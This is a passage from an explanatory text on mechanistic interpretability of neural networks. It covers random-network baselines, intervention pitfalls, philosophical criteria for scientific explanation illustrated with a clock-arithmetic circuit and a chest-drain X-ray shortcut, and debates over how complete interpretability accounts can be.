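Researchers can also find convincing features in a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each sampled feature. A model then used the description to judge whether marked words in new texts activated the feature.

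If a description is good, these judgements should be accurate. In the largest model, accuracy for features from the trained version overlapped with accuracy for features from the random version across the layers. The two versions differed more in small models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a new random vector each time a word appeared. The descriptions of its features were close to useless, which shows that the test can detect meaningless features.

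The descriptions of the random models' features were often true, because a random network still gives each word its own consistent pattern, and an SAE can pick out a feature that responds to that word. But it would be a mistake to infer that the model had learned something. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features, whereas features in the random models tended to respond to only one or a few words.

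In the X-ray network, a feature accurately labeled "bright tube" is therefore weak evidence of a learned shortcut. A chest drain is a bright line on a dark background, and a network with random weights might also respond to it.

### Limits, new data and baselines

The simplest remedy for Sutter and colleagues' result is to allow only linear maps. In their experiments, linear maps became more accurate on the indirect-object task as the model learned it, while flexible maps were accurate from the start. But there is evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, which linear maps would miss. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Their linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that even linear maps can learn part of the task.

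Linear swaps can also mislead by activating a pathway that the network never uses. Suppose one unit is 1 when a drain is present and 0 otherwise, but later layers ignore it. A second unit would raise the pneumothorax score if it were active, but it is always 0. The drain therefore has no effect on the score. If researchers take the activation along the diagonal direction between the two units from an image with a drain, (1, 0), and swap it into an image without one, (0, 0), the second image's activations become (0.5, 0.5) and its score rises. Swapping each unit separately would reveal the error, because neither swap changes the score.

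Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had warned of such dormant pathways. According to Méloux and colleagues, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that the resulting explanations still let people predict and control the model. That is a fair defence if the aim is control, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why the network misdiagnosed a patient last week, when nobody was intervening on it.

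Testing on new data is a better safeguard against flexible maps. Sutter and colleagues proved only that a suitable map exists, and that map may just memorise the answers. When they trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, it was inaccurate. However, maps did generalise to new examples of the same kind, even in random models. The new data therefore have to differ from the training data in a way that matters. For example, an account of the drain shortcut should hold for X-rays from a hospital that uses a different make of drain.

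Null baselines take comparatively little work. Researchers repeat the whole procedure on a network with random weights and count only the improvement over that result as evidence of learning. If accuracy is 85% on the trained network and 80% on the random one, only the difference of five percentage points counts. This check would have exposed both the flexible maps and the overrated feature descriptions, so its absence is a good reason to doubt a study.

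### Whether several accounts can be true

None of these remedies guarantees a single account. Méloux and colleagues considered choosing the simplest circuit, but in their experiments this did not narrow the choice to one, and they saw little reason to reject a circuit for having one extra unit. They suggest stricter criteria that would require researchers to justify leaving a component out. They also suggest combining several kinds of evidence.

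Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a model has a unique underlying explanation, given by its computations over what it has learned to represent. If they are right, at most one account can fully match the network, so tests that several competing accounts pass are too weak. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether a unique explanation is achievable or even needed. They point to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that posit different quantities but give identical predictions.

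To test accounts against each other, it is enough to look for an intervention for which they imply different results. "The network detects a tube" and "these forty units detect a bright line with parallel edges" can both be true, because the second describes the same process in more detail. But suppose one account is that the drain raises the score directly, and another is that it does so only when a lung edge is visible. These imply different effects of the drain in an image with a fully expanded lung, so an engineer can test them by running the network on such an image. If she cannot find an input or intervention that distinguishes two accounts, she can use either to predict and repair the network. Whether both also explain it is a question for theories of explanation.

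### Five tests of the chest-drain hypothesis

Barez and colleagues propose judging every mechanistic claim on five dimensions. They use "completeness" to mean the share of a behaviour that the proposed parts account for, which is a looser criterion than Wang and colleagues'. The table applies the five dimensions to the hypothesis that one direction in the X-ray network responds to chest drains and raises the pneumothorax score.

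| Dimension | Test | Result that would count against the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Estimate how much the direction adds to each image's score, then overwrite it and measure the change | The estimates and the measured changes hardly correlate |
| Completeness | Count the treated patients whose score changes by a meaningful amount when the direction is overwritten | The score changes for only a few of them |
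| Stability | Repeat the search with other random seeds and with slightly different crops and exposures | Each search finds a different direction with different effects |
| Causal validity | Measure necessity and sufficiency, swap the direction between images with and without drains, and check the effect on other diagnoses | A random direction has as much effect |
| Human interpretability | Ask radiologists to predict the network's errors on new images, with and without the explanation | The explanation does not improve their predictions |

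The scheme sets no thresholds for passing its tests. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds, such as what counts as a meaningful change, may be arbitrary, and that running all the tests may take too many resources for large studies. The results also need interpretation. For example, if the direction matters for only half the treated patients, the hypothesis may be true but incomplete, perhaps because the network has a second drain direction.

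Specificity, the part of causal validity that concerns other behaviours, is the effect of an intervention on the behaviour in question divided by the sum of its effects on all the behaviours tested. Suppose that overwriting the direction changes the pneumothorax score by 0.30, the score for fluid around the lung by 0.15 and the score for an enlarged heart by 0.05. Specificity is then 0.30 / 0.50 = 60%. This would count against labelling the direction "pneumothorax" but not against labelling it "drain", because doctors also use chest drains to remove fluid.

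The account can pass the test with radiologists even if the proposed mechanism isn't real, because anyone who knows that the network often misses untreated patients can predict many of its errors. Both groups should therefore see the network's accuracy figures for patients with and without drains, so that any remaining advantage comes from the account of the mechanism.

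## Decide whether a tested mechanism is a scientific explanation

An account of a network, such as a full list of its weights, can be true without explaining what the network does. Philosophers of science have proposed several criteria for explanation, and a circuit that meets one can fail another. The differences are easiest to see in a circuit small enough to describe completely.

### A network that adds on a clock face

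Neel Nanda and colleagues trained small transformers on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Once the total reaches a fixed number, the modulus, counting starts again from zero. With a modulus of 7, 5 + 4 gives 2, because 9 is 2 more than 7. The researchers worked out the network's method from its weights and activations and supported their account with ablations. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, describe the method in three steps:

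1. Turn each number into a rotation.
2. Combine the two rotations into one.
3. For each possible answer, rotate back by that amount, and give the highest logit to the answer that cancels the combined rotation.

With a modulus of 7, each unit could be a seventh of a full turn, or about 51.4 degrees. Then 5 becomes 257.1 degrees, 4 becomes 205.7 degrees, and together they make 462.9 degrees. That is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, which is two sevenths of a turn, so the answer is 2.

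The network works with the cosines and sines of these angles and combines them using identities such as

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

The logit for a possible answer with angle γ rises with cos(α + β − γ). This cosine is 1 for the answer 2, 0.62 for the neighbouring answers 1 and 3, and negative for the rest.

### Derivation from a law

In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that a scientific explanation is a sound deductive argument with at least one general law among its premises. A law is a general statement that is true, and not by accident. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) contrast the statement that all gases expand when heated at constant pressure with the statement that all the members of a certain school board are bald, which may be true but only by coincidence.

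The circuit provides a deduction, since the answer 2 follows from the weights, the two inputs and the rules of arithmetic. But the weights describe only one network, so they are more like the school board example than the gas example. The identity for cosines is general, but it is about angles, not networks. A suitable law might be that every transformer trained in a certain way on modular addition learns to rotate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that circuit research seldom has such laws, and that attempts to find the same circuits across many models have had mixed results.

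They regard this as a weakness of the field. They suggest that a researcher who lists all of a model's features may be like a biologist who names every beetle in an ecosystem but learns nothing about how the beetles evolved or interact. They also argue that sciences with laws to test have tended to progress faster. That is a good reason to look for laws, but it doesn't show that circuits fail to explain, since biologists can explain how a heart pumps without a law about hearts.

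A deduction from general principles is not always an explanation either. We can deduce from the answer, 2, and the second number, 4, that the first number was 5, but the answer does not explain why somebody entered 5. Philosophers usually make this objection with the example of a flagpole. We can calculate its height from its shadow, but the shadow does not explain the height.

### Parts, activities and organisation

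The philosophers called the new mechanists dropped the demand for a law. Rabiza (2024) sets out their criteria in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*. For Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, a mechanism consists of entities and activities, and has start and finish conditions. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen ask scientists to identify the parts, what each part does, and how their organisation produces the phenomenon.

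Rabiza turns these criteria into a strategy for neural networks:

- Decomposition divides the system, both into the operations it must perform and into its structural parts.
- Localisation matches each operation to the part that performs it.
- Recomposition builds a working model from the parts.

For the clock-face network, the operations are the three steps above, and the structural parts include the matrix that converts each input into a vector. Localisation shows that this matrix performs the first step. Recomposition would mean building a network that adds by rotation, much as Chris Olah rebuilt the curve detectors by hand. Rabiza treats recomposition as optional, but it is worth the effort because people are more likely to notice a missing part when they try to make the model work.

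The circuit meets the mechanists' criteria. It starts when the two numbers enter and finishes with the logits, and each step provides what the next one needs. The main doubt is whether its parts are entities in their sense, since the new mechanists developed their account for things like cells, and a rotation in a network is a pattern of numbers. Rabiza assumes that neurons are abstractions of components in the physical hardware, and admits that the issue deserves more discussion. But if an engineer moves the network to a different chip, all the physical components change while the explanation of how it adds stays the same. So it makes more sense to define the parts by their role in the computation, as Rabiza does when he calls them medium-independent.

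### What would change under an intervention

James Woodward's criterion, as Millière and Buckner state it, is that X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability while every other variable stays fixed.

Suppose an engineer turns the network's stored rotation for 5 forward by one step and changes nothing else. If the account is right, the answer should change from 2 to 3. If she instead overwrites the output so that it favours 3, the stored rotation for 5 will not change. Woodward's criterion therefore distinguishes cause from effect, which the deduction from 2 back to 5 did not do.

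Holding everything else fixed also helps with the indirect-object circuit, where other attention heads partly compensated when researchers switched off the name movers. If the researchers also kept those other heads at their usual activations, switching off the name movers would lower the logit for "Mary". The name movers are therefore direct causes of the answer, despite this compensation.

Millière and Buckner argue for interventions because other evidence leaves open how a network produces its answers. A correct answer may come from memory or from a general method, and a probe may find information that the network never uses. They compare probing to working out a word from the ripples made by block letters thrown into a pond. Someone with the right equipment could do it, but that would not show that the pond represented the word.

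In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Millière and Buckner also warn against the re-description fallacy, the mistake of treating a general description of a model, such as "it predicts the next token" or "it multiplies matrices", as if it explained how the model does a task. A network that had memorised every sum in clock arithmetic would also multiply matrices, so that description doesn't distinguish memorising the sums from calculating them.

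However, Woodward's criterion does not determine which causes an explanation should mention. Changing almost any weight a little will change some logit, so a complete list of weights, with the effect of changing each, would contain only causes. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues take causal explanation as their model for explaining AI, but they also note that in an obvious sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, so not every causal explanation will be apt.

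### Covering many cases with few patterns

On another view, associated with Philip Kitcher, an explanation shows that many phenomena follow from a few shared patterns. The circuit does this well within its own task, where one procedure covers all 9,409 possible sums with a modulus of 97, but it covers much less beyond that. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, adds 36 and 59 by combining an approximate sum with the last digit, so an account based on rotation would not apply to it.

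Induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, are a better example of unification. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a head in an earlier layer records at "sat" that the previous word was "cat". When the model reaches the second "cat", an induction head in a later layer uses that record to attend to "sat" and makes "sat" more likely as the next word. This works for words that the model has never seen together. Induction heads develop even in very small transformers, and models reuse them for many tasks, so an account of this circuit helps explain a wide range of behaviour.

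Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a measure of how well an explanation connects several observations, which they call co-explanation:

co-explanation = log₂ [ *P*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …) / ( *P*(*x*₁) × *P*(*x*₂) × … ) ]

The probabilities are the ones the explanation assigns to the observations. Suppose an account of the X-ray network implies that one direction raises both the pneumothorax score and the score for fluid around the lung. If both scores are high in the same half of the images and low in the rest, the account assigns a probability of 0.5 to both being high. Treating the scores as unrelated would give 0.25, so the co-explanation is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. But the bare claim that the two scores always rise together would also have a co-explanation of 1 bit, and it doesn't explain why they do. An analyst who wants unification in Kitcher's sense has to check that the same part of the network contributes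 to both scores.

### Answers to contrastive questions

Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that an explanation answers a why-question, and that the question depends on context. The question includes a contrast, often unspoken, and a view of what sort of reason would be relevant. We therefore can't decide whether the circuit explains the answer 2 until we know what somebody wants to know about that answer.

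The circuit explains well why the network answered 2 rather than 3, because rotating back by two steps cancels the combined rotation and rotating back by three does not. The network answered 2 rather than 9 because seven steps make a full turn. But the circuit does not explain why the network rotates rather than looking up memorised sums, because both kinds of network were possible before training.

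Many practical questions are of yet another kind. The Stanford AI Lab gives three examples: whether a model is robust to certain inputs, whether it treats all groups fairly, and whether it is safe to deploy. Going through the model's operations one by one does not answer any of them. The radiologist may want to know why the X-ray network flagged one patient and not another. "Only the first has a drain" could be a complete answer if the drain made the difference, and she would not need to know which units detected it.

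### The mechanism itself or a description of it

These criteria leave open what kind of thing an explanation is. On the ontic view, the explanation is the mechanism itself, or the facts about it, and it exists whether or not anyone has discovered it. On the epistemic view, an explanation is a description or model that gives someone understanding.

The ontic view guards against explanations that satisfy people but are false. A radiologist who hears that the network detects a lung edge may feel that she understands it, but she does not if it responds to a chest drain instead. An argument for the epistemic view is that every trained network's mechanism is already in its file of weights, so if an explanation were only the mechanism, downloading the file would be enough to explain the network.

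Ayonrinde and Jaburi require mechanistic explanations to be ontic, but they also accept much of the epistemic view. They believe each network contains one underlying explanation, and they want researchers' explanations to match it. They also describe good explanations as compressions that help people understand, though they note that compression alone is not enough, since a zip file is not obviously easier to understand than the original file. They think the best explanation depends on which concepts a person already has and what the person wants to do.

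These claims are compatible if we separate two ways an account can fail. Whether it is true depends on the network, while whether a true account is useful depends on people's knowledge and purposes. A true account could even be useless to everyone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the possibility that a network relies on "alien concepts", which no human could grasp however well they were translated. A mechanism would then explain the network's behaviour in the ontic sense, but nobody could ever have the explanation in the epistemic sense. They conjecture that such concepts are few or unimportant, but offer no argument for this and leave it to future work. For someone judging a particular account, choosing between the two views matters less than checking whether the account is both true and useful.

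### Explanatory virtues

Scientists often have to choose between accounts that both fit the data. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect properties that they think make an explanation more likely to be true, and call them explanatory virtues. The list includes accuracy, consistency, unification and appeal to laws. For choosing between valid explanations they give most weight to three others:

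- simplicity
- fruitfulness, or success in predicting data that the researchers did not have when they devised the explanation
- being hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch

The complete record of a network's arithmetic is accurate, precise and falsifiable, but it has none of these three virtues.

An account is easy to vary if someone can adjust it to fit whatever happens. The Greek myth that winter comes because the goddess Demeter misses her daughter makes a prediction, but we could replace either character and predict the same thing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi express the idea as a score:

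score = log(accuracy) − complexity

An explanation is hard to vary if no small change would raise its score. Suppose an account of the X-ray network predicts, with 90% confidence each time, whether the network will flag each of 100 images, and is right about 90 of them. The logarithm of its accuracy, in base 2, is 90 log₂ 0.9 + 10 log₂ 0.1, or −46.9 bits. An engineer could repair the account by listing the ten exceptions, or by finding a rule that covers them, such as that the network ignores drains in overexposed images. Naming one image out of 100 takes about 6.6 bits. Suppose that stating the rule takes 20 bits, and that either repair makes every prediction certain and correct:

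| Account | log₂(accuracy) | Added complexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −46.9 | 0 | −46.9 |
| With a list of ten exceptions | 0 | 66.4 | −66.4 |
| With the rule about exposure | 0 | 20 | −20 |

The list fits perfectly but lowers the score, because anyone could write such a list for any result. The rule raises the score, so the original account was not hard to vary, and the engineer should adopt the new account.

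The result depends on how we measure complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish counting the entities in an explanation, measuring the length of its description, and finding the shortest program that would produce it. In a sparse autoencoder, for instance, splitting one base64 feature into three adds no complexity if researchers count only active features and only one of the three is active at a time. It does add complexity if they measure description length, because naming a feature takes more bits when there are more to choose from (9 bits for one out of 512, 12 bits for one out of 4,096). Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that switching to description length helped avoid unwanted splitting.

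### Two accounts of how a network combines shuffles

The virtues are supposed to help when two accounts conflict, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi begin their paper with such a conflict. Two teams, one led by Bilal Chughtai and the other by Dashiell Stander, studied small networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group. For example, the elements might be shuffles of a few cards. The network receives two shuffles and must output the single shuffle equivalent to doing one after the other.

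In Chughtai's account, the network represents each shuffle as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. In Stander's account, it sorts the shuffles into classes, such as those that move the top card to third place, and computes the answer from the classes. Wilson Wu and colleagues pointed out that both accounts had seemed valid for the same model, although they were inconsistent with each other.

Chughtai's matrix account does better on unification, because a rotation can be written as a matrix and so the account also covers the clock-face network. Stander's does not extend to that network in the same way, because with a prime modulus the only classes of the kind it uses are trivial, containing either a single number or all of them. Simplicity is harder to apply as a criterion. A mathematician who knows the relevant algebra could state either account in a line, while someone else would need pages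 for both.

But unification probably does not make an account of a network more likely to be true. Physicists have reason to expect the same laws everywhere, but a network trained on shuffles need not use the same method as one trained on a clock, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that networks can add in quite different ways. Van Fraassen went further and denied that a theory's power to explain is a reason to believe it. His scepticism seems about right for unification across separately trained networks, but excessive for fruitfulness, because a correct prediction about new data is evidence on almost any view.

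Ayonrinde and Jaburi see more promise in compact proofs. Researchers turn an account into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for the network. Running every possible input would give the exact accuracy, but it takes a great deal of computation and requires no insight into the network. If an account correctly identifies structure in the weights, it should allow a much shorter proof than this exhaustive check, with a guaranteed accuracy still close to the real one. Researchers can then compare rival accounts by the length of the proof and the strength of the guarantee. Wu and colleagues used such proofs for the shuffle networks to support a new account meant to unify the earlier two. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger models, where superposition adds noise.

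### Whether rival accounts defeat the ontic claim

If two incompatible accounts pass the same tests, at least one is wrong about the network in some respect, but the tests may simply have been too weak to tell them apart. For example, Kenneth Li and colleagues studied a language model trained on the board game Othello and found that its activations encoded which squares were black, white or empty, but only non-linearly. When they altered this encoding, the model's moves changed as expected. Nanda and colleagues then found that the model linearly encodes each square as belonging to the current player or the opponent. Changing this encoding also changed the moves. The later account explains why a linear probe for black and white had done badly, since the current player's colour changes every turn. This is a reason to prefer it, even though both teams' interventions succeeded.

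A harder case arises when no further test could decide between two accounts, as may be true of some of those that Méloux and colleagues found for a single XOR network. Researchers can read every weight in a neural network and repeat every experiment exactly, so we can't suppose, as we could in most sciences, that some hidden fact makes one account right. If both accounts fit all the weights and experimental results, it is hard to see what else about the network could make one true and the other false.

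Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the reality of features and mechanisms with an argument that Hilary Putnam made for scientific theories. Putnam argued that a theory's successful predictions of new phenomena would be a miracle unless the theory were at least approximately true. Rival accounts weaken this argument, because if two incompatible accounts both predict well, at least one of them does so without being entirely true. Both may still be approximately true, as they would be if Chughtai and Stander had each described part of what their networks do. But then an account's success shows only that it has something right, not that it has identified the network's mechanism.

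Even when there are rival accounts, an explanation can meet the requirement to refer to real things in the network, because the activations and their effects are real whichever account we choose. But rival accounts undermine the claim that each network has exactly one true algorithm and that passing the tests reveals it. An engineer can report that certain activations carry information about the drain and raise the score without making that claim.

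### Three why-questions

"Why does the network do this?" can be a question about how the finished network works, why training produced that mechanism, or why the mechanism succeeds in the world. A circuit explains only how the network works.

Rabiza's account shows how easily the first two are confused. Among the activities in a network's mechanism, Rabiza includes backpropagation and error minimisation, which belong to training, as well as the operations by which a finished network classifies an image. Training and classification involve the same weights, but they are different phenomena with different mechanisms, since training changes the weights and classification uses them to produce an answer.

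Nanda and colleagues also studied the clock-face network's training, which Millière and Buckner describe in three phases. The network first memorised the training examples and did badly on other sums. The rotation circuit then formed gradually, but performance on new sums stayed low because the memorised answers still interfered. Finally, weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training, removed the memorised answers, and performance on new sums suddenly rose. Researchers who looked only at performance would have seen an abrupt change. Nanda and colleagues could measure the circuit's gradual growth because they already knew what the circuit was, so answering the first question helped them with the second.

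The three phases describe how the circuit replaced memorisation during training, but they don't fully explain why. Vikrant Varma and colleagues suggest that weight decay favoured the circuit because it was more efficient, meaning that it produced equally strong logits with smaller weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi class this as a non-ontic explanation, since efficiency is a hypothesised measure and not a part of the network. If Varma and colleagues are right, a good explanation of why the circuit replaced memorisation need not be mechanistic by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition.

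A separate, mathematical fact explains why the circuit gives correct answers. Rotations combine the way numbers on a clock do, so any system that rotated accurately would get the sums right, however it came to do so.

The reason a medical model succeeds lies in the world outside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks generalise to the extent that they learn the structure of the world through their training data. The link between drains and pneumothorax is part of that structure, but it exists because doctors treat pneumothorax with drains. If the X-ray network does rely on drains, it scores well on the public test set because most of the pneumothorax images there show one. The same circuit would work the same way in an emergency department but help far less, because patients there usually have the X-ray before the drain. To predict this, the engineer would need to know when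 the hospital takes its X-rays, which she could not learn from the network.

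## Decide how complete the explanation must be

The account of the chest drain covers one influence on one score. Large language models do far more, and even the best attribution graphs leave out much of what happens on a single prompt. Whether a partial account is good enough depends on how much of a model people can understand and what difference the missing parts make.

### The argument from complexity

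In their AI Frontiers essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that large models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact through many weak connections. Scientists seldom explain such systems by starting from their smallest parts. Meteorologists don't follow each molecule of air, and few psychologists try to explain a decision by adding up what each neuron contributes.

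The core of the argument concerns size:

1. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes.
2. People can work only with a short explanation, of perhaps a paragraph or a kilobyte.
3. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, the model itself could probably be far smaller.
4. Compressing an account that much would lose the edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and where risks often arise.

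Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the field should get fewer resources and that people planning for AI safety should assume it will not succeed.

The curve circuit is a useful test of the claims about size. If each of its 50,000 parameters takes four bytes, the weights take up 200 kilobytes, and a 200-character description is a thousand times smaller. Compressing a terabyte to a kilobyte would require a factor of a billion. The circuit therefore shows that researchers can describe part of a network briefly, but not that they could do the same for a whole model.

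An account of a whole model could be useful even if it is very long, provided that people can understand each part without having read all the others. A full account of human physiology is also very long, and doctors look up the part they need.

The third premise is also doubtful. One line of ordinary code does the same job as the clock-face network, so a trained network can be much larger than its task requires. A description can also explain part of a network without giving enough detail to rebuild it. "Lines combine into curves" explains the curve detectors but doesn't give the weights needed to build them. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago. That is a good reason not to expect a short rule for the whole task, but a question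 about one image may still have a short answer, such as that the network mistook a signpost for a leg.

The premise about edge cases is the strongest. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite Bob Rehder of New York University, who wrote that explaining tends to make learners search for general patterns, and that they may then overlook exceptions. His point is about people, so it applies to anyone who studies a network, regardless of the network's internal structure.

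Hendrycks and Hiscott also appeal to the field's record, calling its returns "roughly nonexistent". In one of their examples, researchers found a compelling pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used a different dataset. In another, a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla involved in one task, but those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. These are good reasons not to trust an account outside the data it came from. But "nonexistent" is too strong, since SAE features had already helped a team find a hidden objective. The list of failures also includes saliency maps, which do not describe a mechanism.

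As an alternative, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, in which researchers find a pattern of activity across many neurons that corresponds to a characteristic such as honesty, then strengthen or suppress it. They have a stake in this method because they have used it in their own work. Kästner and Crook define mechanistic interpretability broadly enough to include it, so part of the dispute is about which level of a model's internals to study, rather than whether to study them.

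### Explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think mechanistic interpretability depends on a more hopeful assumption, which they call the principle of explanatory optimism. The strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence that contains explanatory knowledge, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe neural networks do. The weak form is that people can understand most of it. Both forms apply only within some "explanatory complexity class", a term they leave for later work to define.

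They present the principle as a conjecture and offer no argument that it is true. But they say that if someone made a convincing case against even the weak form, researchers in the field should consider working on something else.

The idea draws on an analogy with the theory of computation, where any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. Similarly, people might be able to understand whatever a comparable intelligence understands, given enough time, good explanations and memory aids. But the analogy gives the idea little support, because simulating a network by doing its arithmetic by hand does not make anyone understand it.

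The conjecture is compatible with much of the argument from complexity, because an account that people can understand might exist and still run to thousands of pages. The weak form would also leave the problem of edge cases unsolved. If "most" means the share of variance explained, people could understand most of a model's behaviour and none of its rare failures.

### Six worries and replies

Kästner and Crook reply to six worries about the mechanistic approach. The first is complexity. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, too many to study one by one. Kästner and Crook answer that researchers look for patterns, which can involve many parameters and recur in many places, as the rotated versions of the curve detector do. Software can do some of the searching, and a useful account need not go down to single parameters. But recurring patterns help less with stored facts,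 because knowing how a model recalls the dose of one drug doesn't tell an analyst what dose it has stored for another.

People may also lack the concepts they need to describe what a network does. Kästner and Crook reply that scientists regularly form new concepts, and that Olah's team borrowed the concept of a motif from systems biology to describe recurring patterns of connection in a network. They see little reason to think that networks contain anything humans are fundamentally unable to grasp. But the history of science doesn't show that people can always extend their concepts far enough, even though they have often extended them.

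A third worry is that decades of work with biologists' methods have not yet produced a comprehensive account of the brain. Kästner and Crook are more hopeful about artificial neural networks because researchers know the weights and the training data, can carry out any experiment exactly, and can design networks that are easier to study. Complete access solves the problem of measurement, a large part of the difficulty with brains, but researchers still have to interpret what they measure.

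Some critics doubt that networks have parts with separate functions. Kästner and Crook reply that the parts need not be neurons or layers, and that networks can be divided to varying degrees, so only research can show how far a given network can be. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that removing entire layers often changes a model's behavior little. This suggests the same kind of redundancy as in the indirect-object circuit, and such redundancy makes it harder to establish what any one part does.

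Developers may also release new models faster than anyone can explain the old ones. Kästner and Crook expect some findings to carry over to new models, because systems that perform complex tasks efficiently should tend to work in similar ways and because developers increasingly choose similar architectures. The evidence from addition is less encouraging, since the clock-face network and Claude 3.5 Haiku add by different methods. Kästner and Crook also see an advantage in requiring some mechanistic explanation before society adopts a consequential system, because the delay would give political institutions time to react.

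The last worry is that knowing a system's mechanism won't let us predict how the system behaves in society. Kästner and Crook concede that nobody can predict every effect of using a model in a particular place with its own data, but they maintain that knowledge of the mechanism still generalises better than the results of other XAI methods. The drain shortcut fits both points, since knowing about it helps an engineer predict failures only if she also knows about the hospital's patients.

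Kästner and Crook think none of these worries is fatal, though they do not claim to have removed them. They think people should weigh them when deciding whether a particular system is worth the effort.

### How a false model can explain

Scientific explanations often leave things out, and they often include claims that are strictly false. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that take up no space and do not attract each other, which is not true of any real gas. Yet the law helps explain why heating a sealed container raises the pressure inside. The heated molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and their size makes almost no difference to this.

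Simplifications of this kind are called idealisations, and the philosopher Catherine Elgin describes them as "felicitous falsehoods". They can improve our understanding because the simplified model shares the features that matter with the real thing and differs only in ways that are negligible for the purpose. Will Fleisher applied the idea to XAI in 2022. Critics had objected that a method such as LIME only rationalises a network's output, since its surrogate model works quite differently from the network. Fleisher replied that scientific models also misrepresent their targets and still provide genuine understanding.

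Mechanistic accounts contain idealisations too, such as the fixed attention patterns and merged features of attribution graphs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require explanations to be ontic, which they contrast with explanations that use idealisations and may not correspond to reality. Few published circuits would meet this requirement if it were applied strictly. It is more reasonable to require that the parts in an account exist in the network and that researchers state what they have simplified.

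Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow explanations to vary in detail, and they endorse Dmitry Vaintrob's saying that one can interpret a neural network only at a given scale of precision. Steering a model roughly may need little precision, while guaranteeing its behaviour needs much more. A description at maximum precision would be worse for most purposes because it would include a lot of noise.

### When an omission does harm

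Suppose that an account of the X-ray network describes one pathway for the lung edge and another for the drain. It predicts the network's scores exactly for 980 of 1,000 images. The other 20 patients have a pacemaker, and a pathway that the account omits lowers their scores by 0.5. If the variance of the scores across all the images is 0.09, the share that the account explains is

1 − (0.02 × 0.5²) / 0.09 = 94%

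This is well above the 60% to 80% that is typical for circuits. But the account is wrong about every patient with a pacemaker, and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) is a known complication of implanting one. The network would miss collapsed lungs in these patients, who are at particular risk, and someone who relied on the account would not expect those errors.

If the omitted pathway had instead changed every score by no more than 0.01, leaving it out would matter only for patients whose scores were within 0.01 of the threshold. An omission is dangerous when the missing pathway has a large effect on a few unusual cases, which an average over all cases can easily hide.

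People who use the ideal gas law know that it becomes inaccurate when a gas is close to condensing. An account of a network needs known limits too. To find these limits, an engineer could collect the images on which the network's score differs most from the account's prediction and ask a radiologist what those images have in common. The radiologist in the 2019 study noticed the drains in much the same way. This method works only if the test images include the unusual cases.

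How much an account can omit also depends on what it is meant to show. The engineer can show that the drain raises the score by tracing a single pathway, but to show that no other shortcut affects the score, she has to account for everything that affects it.

### Ambitious and pragmatic programmes

Some researchers still aim for complete understanding, partly because they want to rule out hidden failures. In 2023, Anthropic's *Interpretability Dreams* described what the company's researchers hoped would become possible if they solved the problem of superposition, including ways to handle the scale of large models. Some leading researchers have since lost confidence. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda for the *80,000 Hours* podcast, reported that Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

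Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, disagrees in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares studying a model from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the overall picture may be misleading. Looking directly at the program's internal state can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He also argues that people who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will stop working, which matters because future systems may differ greatly from current ones.

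Gao proposes measuring progress with demanding tests. In one, researchers replace a model's real activations with those their explanations predict, and check whether the model performs as well as before. In another, they apply causal scrubbing to a circuit and again check for lost performance. He admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests, so researchers have to start with weaker ones.

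His main evidence of progress comes from language models that his team trained to have sparse circuits. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels. In the sparse models, about half a dozen channels and neurons were enough to explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity. Gao notes that the comparison is not quite fair, because his team built the sparse models to be easy to interpret, whereas GPT-2 small already existed. He also says that neurons chosen at random from the sparse models are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits.

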